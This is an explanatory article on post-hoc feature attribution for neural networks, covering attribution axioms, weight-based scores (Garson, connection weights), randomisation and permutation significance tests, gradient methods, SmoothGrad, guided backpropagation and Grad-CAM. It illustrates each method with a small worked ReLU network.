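# Post-hoc feature attribution for neural networks: how the methods work, how they are tested and where they fail

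## What a feature attribution is and which question it answers

A feature attribution is a list of numbers, one for each input variable, or feature, of a predictive model. Each number represents how much that feature contributed to the model's output. For a model that estimates an intensive-care patient's risk of death, the features might be age, blood pressure and existing illnesses, and one patient's attribution might include +0.3 for age and −0.1 for blood pressure. In an image classifier the features are pixels, and people usually view the scores as a heatmap, or saliency map. In a language model they are tokens, the words and word fragments that make up a text. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes feature attribution from data attribution, which attributes the output to training examples, and component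 attribution, which attributes it to parts inside the model such as single neurons.

An attribution is post-hoc when someone computes it after training, on a network that nobody built to explain itself.

### A network small enough to check by hand

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers. Supervised training, the most common kind, fits those numbers to examples that each pair an input with the correct answer, called the target. In the simplest layout, the inputs feed a layer of hidden units. Each hidden unit multiplies every input by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The network's output is a weighted sum of the hidden units' outputs.

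An attribution needs that output to be a single number. A network that predicts a price already gives one. A classifier gives a score for every class, so the user has to pick a class. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of the mathematics behind these methods, uses the raw score for the chosen class, before the network converts its scores into probabilities.

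The following network has two inputs and two hidden units:

f(x1, x2) = ReLU(2·x1 + x2) − ReLU(2·x1 − 0.5·x2 − 2)

For the input (2, 1), the first hidden unit receives 2·2 + 1 = 5 and the second receives 2·2 − 0.5·1 − 2 = 1.5. Both values are positive, so the ReLU leaves them unchanged, and the output is 5 − 1.5 = 3.5. For the input (0, 0), the first unit receives 0 and the second receives −2, which the ReLU turns into 0, so the output is 0.

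When x2 is held at 0 and only x1 increases, the output rises from 0 to 2 by x1 = 1. At that point the first unit passes on 2 and the second is exactly at its threshold. The output then stays at 2, because the second unit cancels any further increase in the first. The units pass on 4 and 2 at x1 = 2, and 6 and 4 at x1 = 3.

The gradient of a network gives one slope per input, which is how fast the output changes when that input changes by a tiny amount and the others stay fixed. At (2, 1) both hidden units are active and the formula simplifies to 2 + 1.5·x2. This doesn't contain x1, so the gradient is (0, 1.5). Yet setting x1 to 0 while keeping x2 at 1 would lower the output from 3.5 to 1. Whether x1 contributed to the 3.5 therefore depends on whether we mean the effect of small changes in x1 or the effect of x1 being 2 instead of 0.

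### One prediction, many predictions, and models that need no explaining

The scores for the input (2, 1) would be a local attribution, since they explain one prediction. A global attribution scores a variable over a whole dataset. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a clinical example in which a global method gives age one fixed score, while a local method gives it a different score for each patient. Researchers often compute a global score by averaging the absolute values of the local scores, because a variable that raises some predictions and lowers others could otherwise average to zero. Local and global scores can differ sharply. In the example network, x1 has a slope of zero at (2, 1), but it could be the variable that moves the output most over a dataset in which x1 mostly lies between 0 and 1.

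Some researchers would rather avoid post-hoc attribution and use models simple enough to read directly, such as linear models, small decision trees or generalized additive models (sums of one curve per variable). Haufe and colleagues doubt that this removes the difficulty of interpretation. Even the best possible linear model may put a large weight on a suppressor variable, which is unrelated to the target but helps the model cancel noise in another variable. Readers will probably misinterpret that weight. Simple models do leave fewer variables to investigate, but what a weight means still depends on how the data arose.

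### The model, the data and the world

"Does this variable matter?" can be about how the model uses the variable, whether the variable is associated with the target in the data, or whether changing it in the world would change the outcome. Users of attributions often confuse these questions, though the answers can differ for the same variable.

The question about the model concerns only the function. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) defines stronger and weaker senses in which a function does not depend on a variable. The function may ignore the variable everywhere, ignore it throughout some neighbourhood of the input, or only have zero slope with respect to it at the input itself. The example network ignores x1 throughout a neighbourhood of (2, 1), but not everywhere.

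A variable's association with the target is a property of the data and doesn't depend on any particular model. A variable can be informative on its own, only in combination with others, or only when the others are missing. Raskutti and colleagues give small examples of each. If two fair coins are tossed and the target is 1 when they differ, neither coin alone carries any information about the target, but together they determine it. If x1 and x2 are two copies of one measurement and the target equals that measurement, neither copy adds anything once the other is known. But a model that outputs the average of the two uses both, and changing either one changes its output.

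An experiment on real data shows the difference between these two questions. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model on a US health survey of 25,535 people to predict death within five years. The model used age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. They then computed Shapley values, which average a variable's contribution over all the orders in which the variables could become known, in two ways. Body mass index scored zero when they filled in the unknown variables without regard to the known ones. It received credit when they filled them in with values that were likely given the known ones, because it correlates with variables the model uses.

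Chen and colleagues do not regard either answer as a mistake. An applicant refused a loan needs to know about the bank's model. Using data from the lending site LendingClub, Chen and colleagues set up to ten of each applicant's highest-scoring variables to the average, one at a time. The predicted odds of default fell much further when they chose the variables using scores that disregard correlation. A biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response cares little about one fitted model, since many others would fit as well. For this case, they simulated a response from 40 genes out of 1,000, and the correlation-aware scores recovered more of the 40. The distinction does not depend on these tests, which both slightly favor their conclusion. The loan test measures only the model's prediction, not whether anyone would repay, and they constructed the genetic response themselves.

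Neither kind of score shows what would happen if someone intervened on a variable. *FADO* (Flaxman, Carr and colleagues, 2026) defines a variable's intervention effect as the difference in the average outcome between setting the variable one standard deviation above its mean and one below. It compares this effect with SHAP, a widely used family of Shapley-value methods, on five small causal diagrams. In one diagram, the outcome causes the variable, as a disease causes a symptom. The variable's SHAP importance is high because symptoms predict diseases well, but its intervention effect is zero. In another, a variable affects the outcome entirely through an intermediate variable. If the model's inputs include the intermediate variable, the original cause adds little to the prediction and has low SHAP importance, even though changing it would change the outcome a great deal. A variable that only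 shares a common cause with the outcome has both low SHAP importance and a low intervention effect, provided that the common cause is also an input to the model.

Most attribution methods address the question about the model. Sarpong and Commey note that the scores from these methods can be interpreted causally only under assumptions about how the data arose, and that studies seldom state those assumptions. Advice such as "raise this variable and the risk will fall" depends on such assumptions.

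### What people require of the scores

Even if the question is about the model, there is no way to measure each feature's true contribution directly. When a heatmap looks wrong, the fault may lie with the network or with the attribution method. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) concluded in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that experiments could not separate these errors, and they stated requirements that any method should meet.

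Their requirements refer to a baseline, the reference input from which contributions are measured. They justify using one by analogy with blame, because blaming something for a result means comparing that result with what would have happened without it. For an image, the baseline might be all black. Other common choices are all zeros or the dataset average.

Completeness requires the scores to add up to the output minus the output at the baseline. (For Shapley values, this property is called efficiency.) In the example network with baseline (0, 0), the scores of x1 and x2 must sum to 3.5. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, point out that completeness gives the size and sign of a score their meaning, so a score of 2 represents two units of output. Completeness does not determine how the total is divided between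 the features, since scores of 3.5 and 0 satisfy it, and so do 10 and −6.5.

A weaker requirement than completeness is that if the input and baseline differ in only one variable and produce different outputs, that variable must receive a nonzero score. The plain gradient fails this requirement. Between (0, 0) and (2, 0), only x1 changes and the output rises from 0 to 2, but the slope at (2, 0) is zero, so x1 receives a score of zero. Sundararajan and colleagues made the same point with 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which for positive x is half the example network's output at (x, 0).

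Most methods also aim to give a score of zero to any variable that the function never uses. The body mass index result violates this rule, and Chen and colleagues accept the violation when the purpose is to learn about the data. A variable that the function depends on heavily can also score zero, if its effect rises and then falls back on the way from baseline to input.

Implementation invariance is the requirement that two networks computing the same function get the same scores. Sundararajan and colleagues construct such a pair:

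ReLU(ReLU(x1) − 1 − ReLU(x2)) and ReLU(ReLU(x1 − 1) − ReLU(x2))

The hidden parts differ whenever x1 is below 1, but both outputs are zero there, so the two networks agree on every input. Yet two well-known methods that pass scores backwards through the layers give them different attributions at (3, 1). Training could produce either network depending on its starting point, and a user who cares about the model's behaviour would not want the explanation to depend on which one it produced. Someone studying the internal computation might want the explanation to reflect the difference, so whether to require identical attributions for networks that agree on every input also depends on the purpose.

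Different methods can meet every requirement here and still give different attributions. For the function min(x1, x2), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, attributes the whole output of 1 to x1. Averaging over the two orders of switching the variables on attributes one half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective. Haufe and colleagues go further, arguing that such axioms are useful sanity checks but do not define a correct explanation.

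### Five choices behind a score

The designer of a method has to decide whatever the requirements leave open. Sarpong and Commey sort these decisions into five kinds. A method need not involve all five, but every method that splits one prediction into additive scores involves at least one, whether or not its users know it.

| Choice | What it settles | In the example network, at (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
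| Value function | What the model outputs when one knows only some of the variables | Knowing only x1 = 2: either f(2, 0) = 2, or the average output over values of x2 that occur alongside x1 = 2 |
| Reference | The input that serves as the comparison | (0, 0) leaves 3.5 to share out; (2, 0) leaves 1.5, all of it due to x2 |
| Path | The route from the reference to the input | From (0, 0), x1 first: 2 for x1, 1.5 for x2. With x2 first: 2.5 for x1, 1 for x2 |
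| Perturbation distribution | Which altered inputs to try, and how far away | Small changes show no effect of x1; samples with x1 below 1.25 do |
| Conservation rule | Which quantity to pass back through the layers, and how to divide it | How to split the first unit's 5 between 2·x1 = 4 and x2 = 1, and where the second unit's bias of −2 goes |

Changing just one of these can change the answer. Sarpong and Commey apply integrated gradients twice to the function x1·x2 at (1, 1). With baseline (0, 0), each variable scores 1/2, while with baseline (1, 0), x1 scores 0 and x2 scores 1. Both calculations are correct, and only the baseline differs. In the second baseline, x1 already has its final value, so it scores 0. An attribution is therefore hard to interpret without its baseline, and the survey ends with a checklist of what to report.

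### From ecology to language models

People were scoring the inputs of neural networks long before deep learning. Early work cited in R Documentation's *olden {NeuralNetTools}* includes Garson's 1991 article on interpreting connection weights, a 1995 paper by Goh in an engineering journal, and the randomisation approach that Olden and Jackson published for ecologists in 2002. Other methods used slopes, and *NeuralSens* (2020), a paper on software for this kind of analysis, lists partial-derivative methods from 1995 onwards. *Review and comparison of methods to study the contribution of variables*, by the ecologists Gevrey, Dimopoulos and Lek, compares seven methods. The early scores are still in use. CRAN, the software archive of the R language, distributes a package that computes both Garson's score and Olden and Jackson's, and *A novel MOF-based electrochemical sensor for simultaneous quantification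 of nitrophenols* used Garson's to rank the input currents of a network. In the 2010s, image classifiers became the main object of study, with thousands of pixels as inputs instead of a handful of measured variables. By 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues were also applying attribution to a translation system, where most of the score for the German "morgen" came from the English "morning". Researchers now compute attributions for large language models, with the tokens of the prompt as the variables.

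## Scoring variables from a network's weights and testing the scores by randomisation

Garson's algorithm and the connection weights method of Olden and Jackson score variables directly from a network's trained weights. The scores are global, and computing them takes a few multiplications and no data. *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy, 2018) names the two methods as the popular choices for neural networks.

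Both start from the same products of weights. A network with one hidden layer has one route from each input to the output through each hidden unit. The strength of a route is the weight into the unit multiplied by the weight out of it, or w_ij·v_j for input i and hidden unit j. In the example network, whose output weights are 1 and −1, the routes from x1 have strengths 2·1 = 2 and 2·(−1) = −2. The routes from x2 have strengths 1·1 = 1 and −0.5·(−1) = 0.5.

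### Garson's algorithm and connection weights

Garson's algorithm drops the signs of these products and turns them into shares. Within each hidden unit, an input's share is the size of its product divided by the total for all inputs. The score is the average share over the m hidden units:

Garson score of input i = (1/m) · Σ_j ( |w_ij·v_j| / Σ_k |w_kj·v_j| )

In the example network, x1's share is 2/3 in the first unit and 2/2.5 = 4/5 in the second, which average to 73%. The other 27% goes to x2. Rodríguez-García and Cárdenas-Montes (2021), in *Understanding the input-output relationship of neural networks in the time series forecasting*, give the same formula without the factor 1/m. They took it from later papers because Garson's article was unavailable to them.

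Connection weights keep the signs and skip the shares:

Connection weight of input i = Σ_j w_ij·v_j

This gives x1 a score of 2 − 2 = 0 and x2 a score of 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, so x1 is either the dominant variable or irrelevant, depending on the formula.

Kingston, Maier and Lambert explain in *Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks for Hydrological Prediction* that Garson's score adds the absolute values of effects that should partly cancel, as when an input raises the output through one hidden unit and lowers it through another. The formula also has v_j in both the numerator and the denominator, so v_j cancels, and a hidden unit that barely affects the output counts as much as one that dominates it.

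Connection weights let opposite effects cancel even where the two hidden units are not both active. They equal the slopes that the network would have if every ReLU passed its input on unchanged. At (2, 1) both units are active, so the scores match the gradient, (0, 1.5). In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, a variable's connection weight is also the sum of the output's slopes at very low and very high values of that variable. For x1 both slopes are zero, so its score is zero, even though the output rises from 0 to 3.5 as x1 goes from −0.5 to 1.25 with x2 at 1.

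Neither formula contains the biases, which determine where each hidden unit switches on. The next table shows how much this omission matters for inputs between 0 and 3.

| Change to the example network | Output | Garson, x1 and x2 | Connection weights, x1 and x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | f | 73%, 27% | 0, 1.5 |
| Second unit's bias is −100 instead of −2 | 2·x1 + x2 | 73%, 27% | 0, 1.5 |
| Second unit's bias is +10 instead of −2 | 1.5·x2 − 10 | 73%, 27% | 0, 1.5 |
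| The two output weights change places | −f | 73%, 27% | 0, −1.5 |
| A third unit, ReLU(10·x1 − 1000), with output weight 1 | f | 82%, 18% | 10, 1.5 |

Both scores are the same whether the second unit has a bias of −100 or +10, although the bias changes the effect of x1. At −100, the unit never switches on and x1 has twice the slope of x2. At +10, the unit never switches off and x1 has no effect.

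The last row illustrates the objection behind implementation invariance, which is that networks with very different weights can compute the same function. The third unit stays at zero until x1 exceeds 100, so the two networks make identical predictions whenever x1 is 100 or less. But the connection weight of x1 goes from 0 to 10, making x1 the highest-scoring variable.

*Understanding Weight Similarity of Neural Networks via Chain Normalization Rule and Hypothesis-Training-Testing* (2022) illustrates that reordering the hidden units, along with the weights attached to them, keeps the function the same. It also leaves both scores unchanged, because they add over hidden units. Reordering the output weights alone can change the function, as the fourth row of the table shows. *When Can a Rewiring Control Test LLM Weight Readers?* (2026) applies this kind of rewiring to trained classifiers. It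 keeps the list of weights and their overall size the same, yet the selected rewirings changed the prediction on a median of 86.9% of 10,000 random inputs. Garson's score, in the form given here, would stay the same.

For deeper networks, the connection weights method multiplies the weights along every route through the layers and adds up the products. Each additional layer brings another set of biases and nonlinear functions that the method ignores. Garson's algorithm, as implemented in the R package NeuralNetTools, works only with a single hidden layer and a single output. The package's manual page *Variable importance using connection weights* warns against comparing connection weights between models, because only their signs and relative sizes within one network are meaningful.

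### Shuffling the response and retraining

Even a network trained on pure noise ends up with weights that aren't zero, and therefore with scores that aren't zero. Olden and Jackson (2002), in *Illuminating the "black box"*, proposed a randomisation test to tell the two situations apart. It runs as follows:

1. Train a network on the real data and keep a copy of its starting weights. Record every product w_ij·v_j and every variable's connection weight.
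2. Shuffle the response, the variable that the network predicts, across the cases. Leave the inputs as they are.
3. Train a network of the same design on the shuffled data, from the same starting weights, and record the same quantities.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a large number of times.
5. For each quantity, find the proportion of shuffled runs that gave a value at least as far from zero as the real one. This is the p-value.

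If we count the real run among the results, 999 shuffles allow a p-value as low as 0.001. Reusing the starting weights removes one source of variation unrelated to the data. Özesmi, Özesmi and Tan found in *Methodological Issues in Building, Training, and Testing Artificial Neural Networks* that a new random start changed a model's accuracy about as much as a new learning rate did.

Researchers have also used shuffling for other purposes. Kemp, Zaradic and Hansen (2007), in *An approach for determining relative input parameter importance and significance*, randomise the inputs one at a time instead of the response. Researchers later retrained image classifiers on shuffled labels to check saliency maps.

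Shuffling the response breaks its link with all of the inputs at once, so the null hypothesis is that no input is related to the response. A small p-value for x1 means that a network trained on shuffled data would rarely give x1 so large a score. It doesn't mean that x1 adds anything once the other variables are known. If other variables do predict the response, training on the real data may also enlarge the weights of an irrelevant input, an effect that networks trained on shuffled responses don't reproduce.

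Researchers use the test both to select variables and to prune the network. Özesmi and colleagues recommend removing the connections whose products are not significant, to make the network diagram easier to read. But a network with 15 inputs and 5 hidden units has 75 products, and about four would pass a 5% threshold by chance. It's also unclear what the product for a given hidden unit should be compared with, because that unit may compute something different after retraining. Starting from the same weights makes this less likely but doesn't prevent it. A variable's connection weight avoids this problem because it is summed over all the hidden units.

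Kingston and colleagues tried a variation of the test on artificial data with a known answer. Each value in their time series was 0.3 times the previous value, minus 0.6 times the value four steps back, minus 0.5 times the value nine steps back, plus random noise. Their network started with five hidden units and the last 15 values as inputs. They removed the inputs and hidden units that were not significant at the 95% level, retrained, and tested again until everything left was significant. This took seven rounds with backpropagation, the standard training method, and four with a search algorithm less prone to getting stuck in a poor solution. Both networks ended with only the three correct inputs and no hidden units, and the second network's weights of 0.31, −0.68 and −0.56 were close to the true coefficients.

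The intermediate results are less reassuring. The first of the four rounds removed three hidden units but none of the twelve irrelevant inputs. In the resulting network, the values 12 and 13 steps back had by far the largest connection weights, about 3.5 each, although the series depends on neither. The three real inputs scored 0.87, −1.34 and −0.99. This network's prediction error was 0.542, against 0.544 for the correct one, so anyone choosing between them by error would have picked the one with the misleading scores. Their plotted predictions also almost coincided. The objection that networks with different weights can make similar predictions therefore applies to trained networks as well as contrived ones. The eventual success was also in an easy case, because a network without hidden units is a linear regression and its connection weights are the coefficients.

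In a large dataset, even a variable with a tiny effect can have a significant score, because the scores from shuffled responses usually cluster more tightly around zero as the dataset grows. Significance also does not show that a variable causes the outcome, since a symptom of the outcome can pass the test as easily as a cause can. And an association may hold in only one dataset. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a model from Özesmi and colleagues scored 0.746 on its training data but 0.511 on independent data.

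### Which score ranks variables best

Two comparisons by ecologists reached opposite conclusions about weight-based scores. Gevrey and colleagues predicted the density of brown trout spawning nests from habitat characteristics and applied their seven methods to the resulting model. They found partial derivatives, the slopes of the output with respect to each input, the most useful because they gave the most complete results. They ranked second a profile method, which varies one input while holding the others at fixed values. They judged that the weights method ordered the inputs well but was unstable.

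In *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, Olden, Joy and Death (2004) objected that nobody knows the true importance of a variable in field data. They therefore simulated data with defined numerical relationships and compared each method's ranking of the variables with the true one. Connection weights reached an average similarity of 0.92, while the other methods scored between 0.28 and 0.74. Only connection weights consistently ranked all the variables correctly. Garson's algorithm did worst, although ecologists used it most.

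Each team ranked one of its own methods first. Park and Lek (2016), in *Artificial Neural Networks*, present the two comparisons together and trace partial derivatives to work by Dimopoulos and colleagues and the profile method to Lek and colleagues. Dimopoulos and Lek both co-wrote the trout comparison, and Olden had helped to introduce connection weights. The teams also judged the methods by different standards, since a method can show in detail how the output responds to a variable and still rank the variables badly.

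The simulation has the better standard, but its result holds only for relationships like the simulated ones. Olden and colleagues think that it generalises to other data, though there is reason to doubt this for nonlinear relationships. When the response rises or falls steadily with each variable, a single signed number can describe the effect, and a simulation made of such relationships would favour connection weights. Connection weights can fail when the response falls and then rises. For example, a network can compute the absolute value of x1 as ReLU(x1) + ReLU(−x1). The connection weight of x1 is then 1 − 1 = 0, even though x1 is the only variable that affects the output. Garson's algorithm, which performed worst in the simulation, correctly gives x1 100% of the importance.

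Later papers have relied on the 2004 result in quite different settings. *Estimating How Sounds Modulate Orientation Representation in the Primary Visual Cortex* scores cortical neurons by their connection weights and justifies the choice by repeating, nearly word for word, the 2004 claim that this approach provides the best methodology. Whether the approach is best for that network depends on how the output responds to each neuron.

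On real data, the two scores may agree on the top variable and little else. Rodríguez-García and Cárdenas-Montes forecast weekly radon levels in an underground physics laboratory in Spain, using the previous 12 weeks as inputs and 55 hidden units. Both scores ranked the most recent week first, but the connection-weights score fell faster for earlier weeks. The top ranking is easy to believe, because repeating last week's level as the forecast gave an error of 11.42, close to the network's 10.51. The data could not show which score was right about the earlier weeks.

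### Testing slopes instead of weights

Slopes avoid some of these problems because the slope at a data point depends on the biases and on which hidden units are active there. A hidden unit that never switches on doesn't affect the slopes. Horel and Giesecke's *Significance tests for neural networks* (2020) bases a test for networks with one hidden layer on a weighted average of the squared slopes, so positive and negative slopes can't cancel. According to Mandel and Barnett's *Permutation-Based Hypothesis Testing for Neural Networks* (2024), the test relies on how this average behaves in large samples.

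Mandel and Barnett test variables by shuffling their values because they are wary of large-sample theory for neural networks. Many of that theory's results require training to have found the best possible weights, which is hard to achieve and may be impossible to verify. To test x1, they train a network, compute the slope with respect to x1 at every data point and average the squared slopes. Then they shuffle the values of x1 across the cases, leaving the response and the other inputs unchanged, retrain the network and compute the average again. The p-value is the proportion of shuffled runs whose average is at least as large as the average from the unshuffled data.

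In the example network, the slope with respect to x1 is 2 at (0.5, 1) and 0 at (2, 1). For a dataset of those two points, the average squared slope is (4 + 0)/2 = 2, whereas the connection weight was 0. The null hypothesis is also closer to what most users want to know, because the other inputs keep their relation to the response, so the test concerns x1 alone rather than all the inputs together.

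A second test checks whether an association is linear. Mandel and Barnett fit a generalized additive model in which the tested variable has a constant slope, then shuffle the model's residuals and add them back to its predictions. In the new data, the tested variable has a linear effect and the other variables keep their fitted curves. Retraining networks on these data shows how much a network's slope varies from point to point when the true effect is linear.

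The tests' error rates come from simulations with 500 cases per dataset and 500 shuffles per test. At a threshold of 5%, the association test wrongly flagged an irrelevant variable in 2.4% to 5.6% of runs, across three kinds of relationship and networks with one or two hidden layers. It detected linear effects about as well as linear regression did, but slightly less well when the effects were weak. For jagged relationships that depended on products of variables, it did much better than regression or additive models. When the true relationship was a straight line, the linearity test wrongly rejected linearity 5% of the time. It detected a quadratic and a cubic effect in every run, a sine wave in 86% and an absolute value in 94%.

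These figures are for independent inputs. When Mandel and Barnett correlated the inputs, the association test's false alarm rate rose from 5% to 9% at an average absolute correlation of 0.13, and to 32% at 0.60. They attribute this to the shuffling, which breaks the correlation between x1 and the other variables. A likely mechanism is that a network trained on the real data can use an irrelevant variable as a partial substitute for relevant ones correlated with it, which inflates the variable's score. Networks retrained after shuffling would tend to use the variable less, so the test would compare an inflated score with scores that are not inflated.

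The 0.60 comes from a real questionnaire on concussion symptoms. In the test on that questionnaire's data, the headache and dizziness scores were both associated with the total symptom score, with no sign that either relationship was curved. This is correct, because the total is a sum that includes both scores. But it shows only that the test can detect real associations among correlated inputs, so it doesn't bear on the 32%, which concerns associations that don't exist.

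Their other application used data from 2,890 people with and without Parkinson's disease. In the network test, two of three suspected genes were significant and neither of two comparison genes was. Linear regression and an additive model gave the same pattern of significance. The network test is more useful when the simpler models fit badly, but it takes a lot of computation because each variable needs its own shuffles. With 500 shuffles for each of five genes, it would mean training 2,500 networks. Olden and Jackson's test needs only one set of shuffles for all the variables.

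Like the plain gradient, the test misses effects that lie between the data points. If x2 is always 0 and x1 is either −1 or 2, x1 fully determines the example network's output, yet its slope is zero at both points, so the average squared slope is zero too. Mandel and Barnett treat a slope of zero at every data point as a sign that there is no association. This is reasonable when the data fill a variable's range, but risky when the variable takes only a few separate values, such as yes or no.

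### A weight-based score for single predictions

Oh (2025), in *A method for explaining individual predictions in neural networks*, adapts weight-based scoring to local attribution with a method called NNexplainer. An input's contribution to a hidden unit is its value times the weight connecting them. The method multiplies each contribution by the unit's transformation rate, the ratio of the unit's output to its input, and passes the result to the next layer. For a ReLU, the rate is 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it isn't.

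This deals with several of the objections to the global scores. It preserves signs and the effect of the output weights, and the idle third unit in the table above would contribute nothing because its rate is 0. Oh also says that the explanation for a given input is unique and stable as long as the model stays the same. That is true of any fixed formula, including Garson's, and has no bearing on whether the scores are right.

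The biases remain a problem because Oh's published algorithm has no term for them. In the example network at (2, 1), both units are active, so both rates are 1. The contribution of x1 is 4 − 4 = 0 and that of x2 is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. These add up to 1.5, but the output is 3.5, and the missing 2 comes from the second unit's bias. One could instead define the rate as the unit's actual output divided by its input without the bias, which is 1.5/3.5 for the second unit. The contributions would then be about 2.29 for x1 and 1.21 for x2, which add up to 3.5, so x1 would account for most of the output instead of none of it.

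Oh's example uses a network that predicts house prices in Boston. For one house, the network predicted 29.06, in thousands of dollars, and the variables' contributions added up to that figure. They included +71.67 for the number of rooms and −24.98 for the local ratio of pupils to teachers. The contributions are relative to an input of zero, so a variable with a value of zero always scores zero. The variable for bordering the Charles River scored zero for this house because it was coded 0. If the dataset had used 1 for houses away from the river, the same fact could have received a nonzero score.

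Using zero as the baseline can even reverse a score's sign. For the same house and network, NNexplainer gave −8.56 to the percentage of residents whom the dataset classes as "lower status", whereas SHAP gave it +2.14. SHAP started from the average prediction of 23.18, and the house's percentage, 7.53, was low enough to raise the predicted price above that average. NNexplainer compared the same percentage with zero, relative to which it lowered the predicted price. Oh cautions that the two methods' values mean different things.

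For a ReLU network without biases, NNexplainer's contribution is the input's value multiplied by the slope of the output with respect to that input, because a ReLU's transformation rate equals its slope. The weight-based score is therefore also a gradient-based score, and it still gives x1 zero at (2, 1).

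## Gradients, backward relevance rules and integrated gradients

The slope of the example network's output with respect to x1 is zero at (2, 1) because the effect of x1 has saturated. With x2 at 1, the output rises from 1 to 3.5 as x1 goes from 0 to 1.25, then stays at 3.5, so the slope at x1 = 2 does not reflect this increase. Several later methods try to recover such effects while keeping the gradient's main advantage, speed.

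Switching inputs off one at a time can also miss inputs that matter. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a small network that computes 1 − ReLU(1 − x1 − x2). Its output rises to 1 and stays there once the inputs add up to 1. At (1, 1) the gradient is zero for both inputs, and setting either one to 0 leaves the output at 1, although setting both to 0 lowers it to 0.

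### The gradient, and the gradient times the input

Backpropagation computes all the slopes in one pass from the output back to the inputs. It starts with a signal of 1 at the output and multiplies it by each weight on the way. The signal passes through a ReLU only if the unit is active. In the example network, the first hidden unit receives a signal of 1 and the second receives −1. Both units are active at (2, 1), so x1 receives 2·1 + 2·(−1) = 0, and x2 receives 1·1 − 0.5·(−1) = 1.5. For images, a gradient saliency map often shows the absolute values of these slopes.

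A slope measures how much the output would change if an input changed, which can differ from how much that input contributed to the output. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with an investor whose capital in ten years will be 1.05·x1 + 10·x2. The investor has put $100,000 into x1 and $1,000 into x2. The slope is larger for x2, where an extra dollar would return about ten times as much, but x1 supplies $105,000 of the final $115,000. Multiplying each slope by its input gives the two contributions, $105,000 and $10,000, and this score is called gradient times input.

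In the example network, gradient times input gives (0, 1.5), the same scores as NNexplainer, and omits the same contribution of 2 from the second unit's bias. The score can also change abruptly. Shrikumar and colleagues consider a single unit, ReLU(x − 10). When x passes 10, the output rises continuously from 0, but gradient times input jumps from 0 to slightly more than 10, leaving −10 for the bias.

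### SmoothGrad

In deep image classifiers the slopes vary so much from pixel to pixel that their heatmaps look noisy. SmoothGrad adds random noise to the input many times and averages the gradients:

SmoothGrad score of input i = (1/N) · Σ_n ∂f/∂x_i, taken at x + noise_n

For the example network at (2, 1), normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 gives average slopes of about 0.15 for x1 and 1.46 for x2. In about 7% of the noisy copies, the second unit falls below its threshold and x1 has a slope of 2. With a standard deviation of 1, the averages are 0.44 and 1.37. SmoothGrad therefore recovers some of x1's effect, but the amount depends on the noise level the user picks.

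Sarpong and Commey explain that SmoothGrad's average gradient is the exact gradient of a smoothed function, whose value at each input is the network's average output over noisy copies of that input. When SmoothGrad averages the absolute values of the gradients instead, the result is not the gradient of any smoothed version of the network.

### Guided backpropagation and image recovery

Two other methods produce cleaner heatmaps by changing how the backward signal passes through a ReLU. Deconvolution lets the signal through if it is positive, whether or not the unit is active. Guided backpropagation lets it through only if the signal is positive and the unit is active.

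In the example network, both rules block the second unit's signal of −1, so both give the scores (2, 1), which are the first unit's weights. These scores match the input only by coincidence. If we explain −f instead of f, the two signals change sign, only the second unit's signal passes, and the scores are (2, −0.5). The score of x1 is therefore +2 for both f and −f, although both functions have zero slope with respect to x1.

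The same thing happens with image classes. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, tested the methods on VGG-16, a widely used image classifier. For each of 10,000 images, they picked two classes at random and compared the heatmaps. Those from guided backpropagation and deconvolution hardly changed between classes, while the plain gradient's changed far more. They also altered a picture of a panda very slightly so that the network classified it as a busby. The gradient heatmap changed a great deal, while the other two stayed almost the same.

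Nie and colleagues' explanation is that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the image. They prove this for a network with random weights and one convolutional layer, which slides many small filters (patterns of weights) across the image. The filters that respond to a patch of the image point roughly in the patch's direction, so their average resembles the patch. The plain gradient combines these filters using positive and negative weights from the next layer, whose contributions largely cancel and leave noise. Guided backpropagation discards the negative weights, so the patch remains whichever class the user asked about, and the patches together make up the image.

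Small patches make the image easier to recover. Nie and colleagues estimate that accurate recovery needs at most about a thousand filters when each covers 3 × 3 pixels in three colours. When they connected each hidden unit to the whole image, even 70,000 units reproduced it less well than 64 small filters did. Deconvolution produced only noise in the random network until they added max-pooling, a layer that keeps the largest value in each small window.

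Trained filters aren't random, so the proof doesn't directly apply to them. Nie and colleagues argue that trained convolutional layers filter out some patches, such as those without edges, and that guided backpropagation reconstructs the rest. This part of the argument rests on approximations, but the class comparisons on the trained VGG-16 support it, as do weight-randomisation checks, in which researchers replace trained weights with random ones. The heatmap may still show which parts of the image the convolutional layers respond to, but not why the network chose one class over another.

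### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM is designed to show which regions support a particular class. It scores positions in the last convolutional layer, whose output is a stack of grids called feature maps. Sarpong and Commey give the rule in two steps. For each feature map k, Grad-CAM averages the slope of the class score over all Z positions, which gives the map one weight. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative results to zero:

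weight_k = (1/Z) · Σ_p ∂f/∂A_k(p)

Grad-CAM(p) = ReLU( Σ_k weight_k · A_k(p) )

Here A_k(p) is the value of feature map k at position p. The result is coarse because the last convolutional layers of a network such as ResNet-50 have only 7 × 7 positions, and software enlarges this grid to the size of the image.

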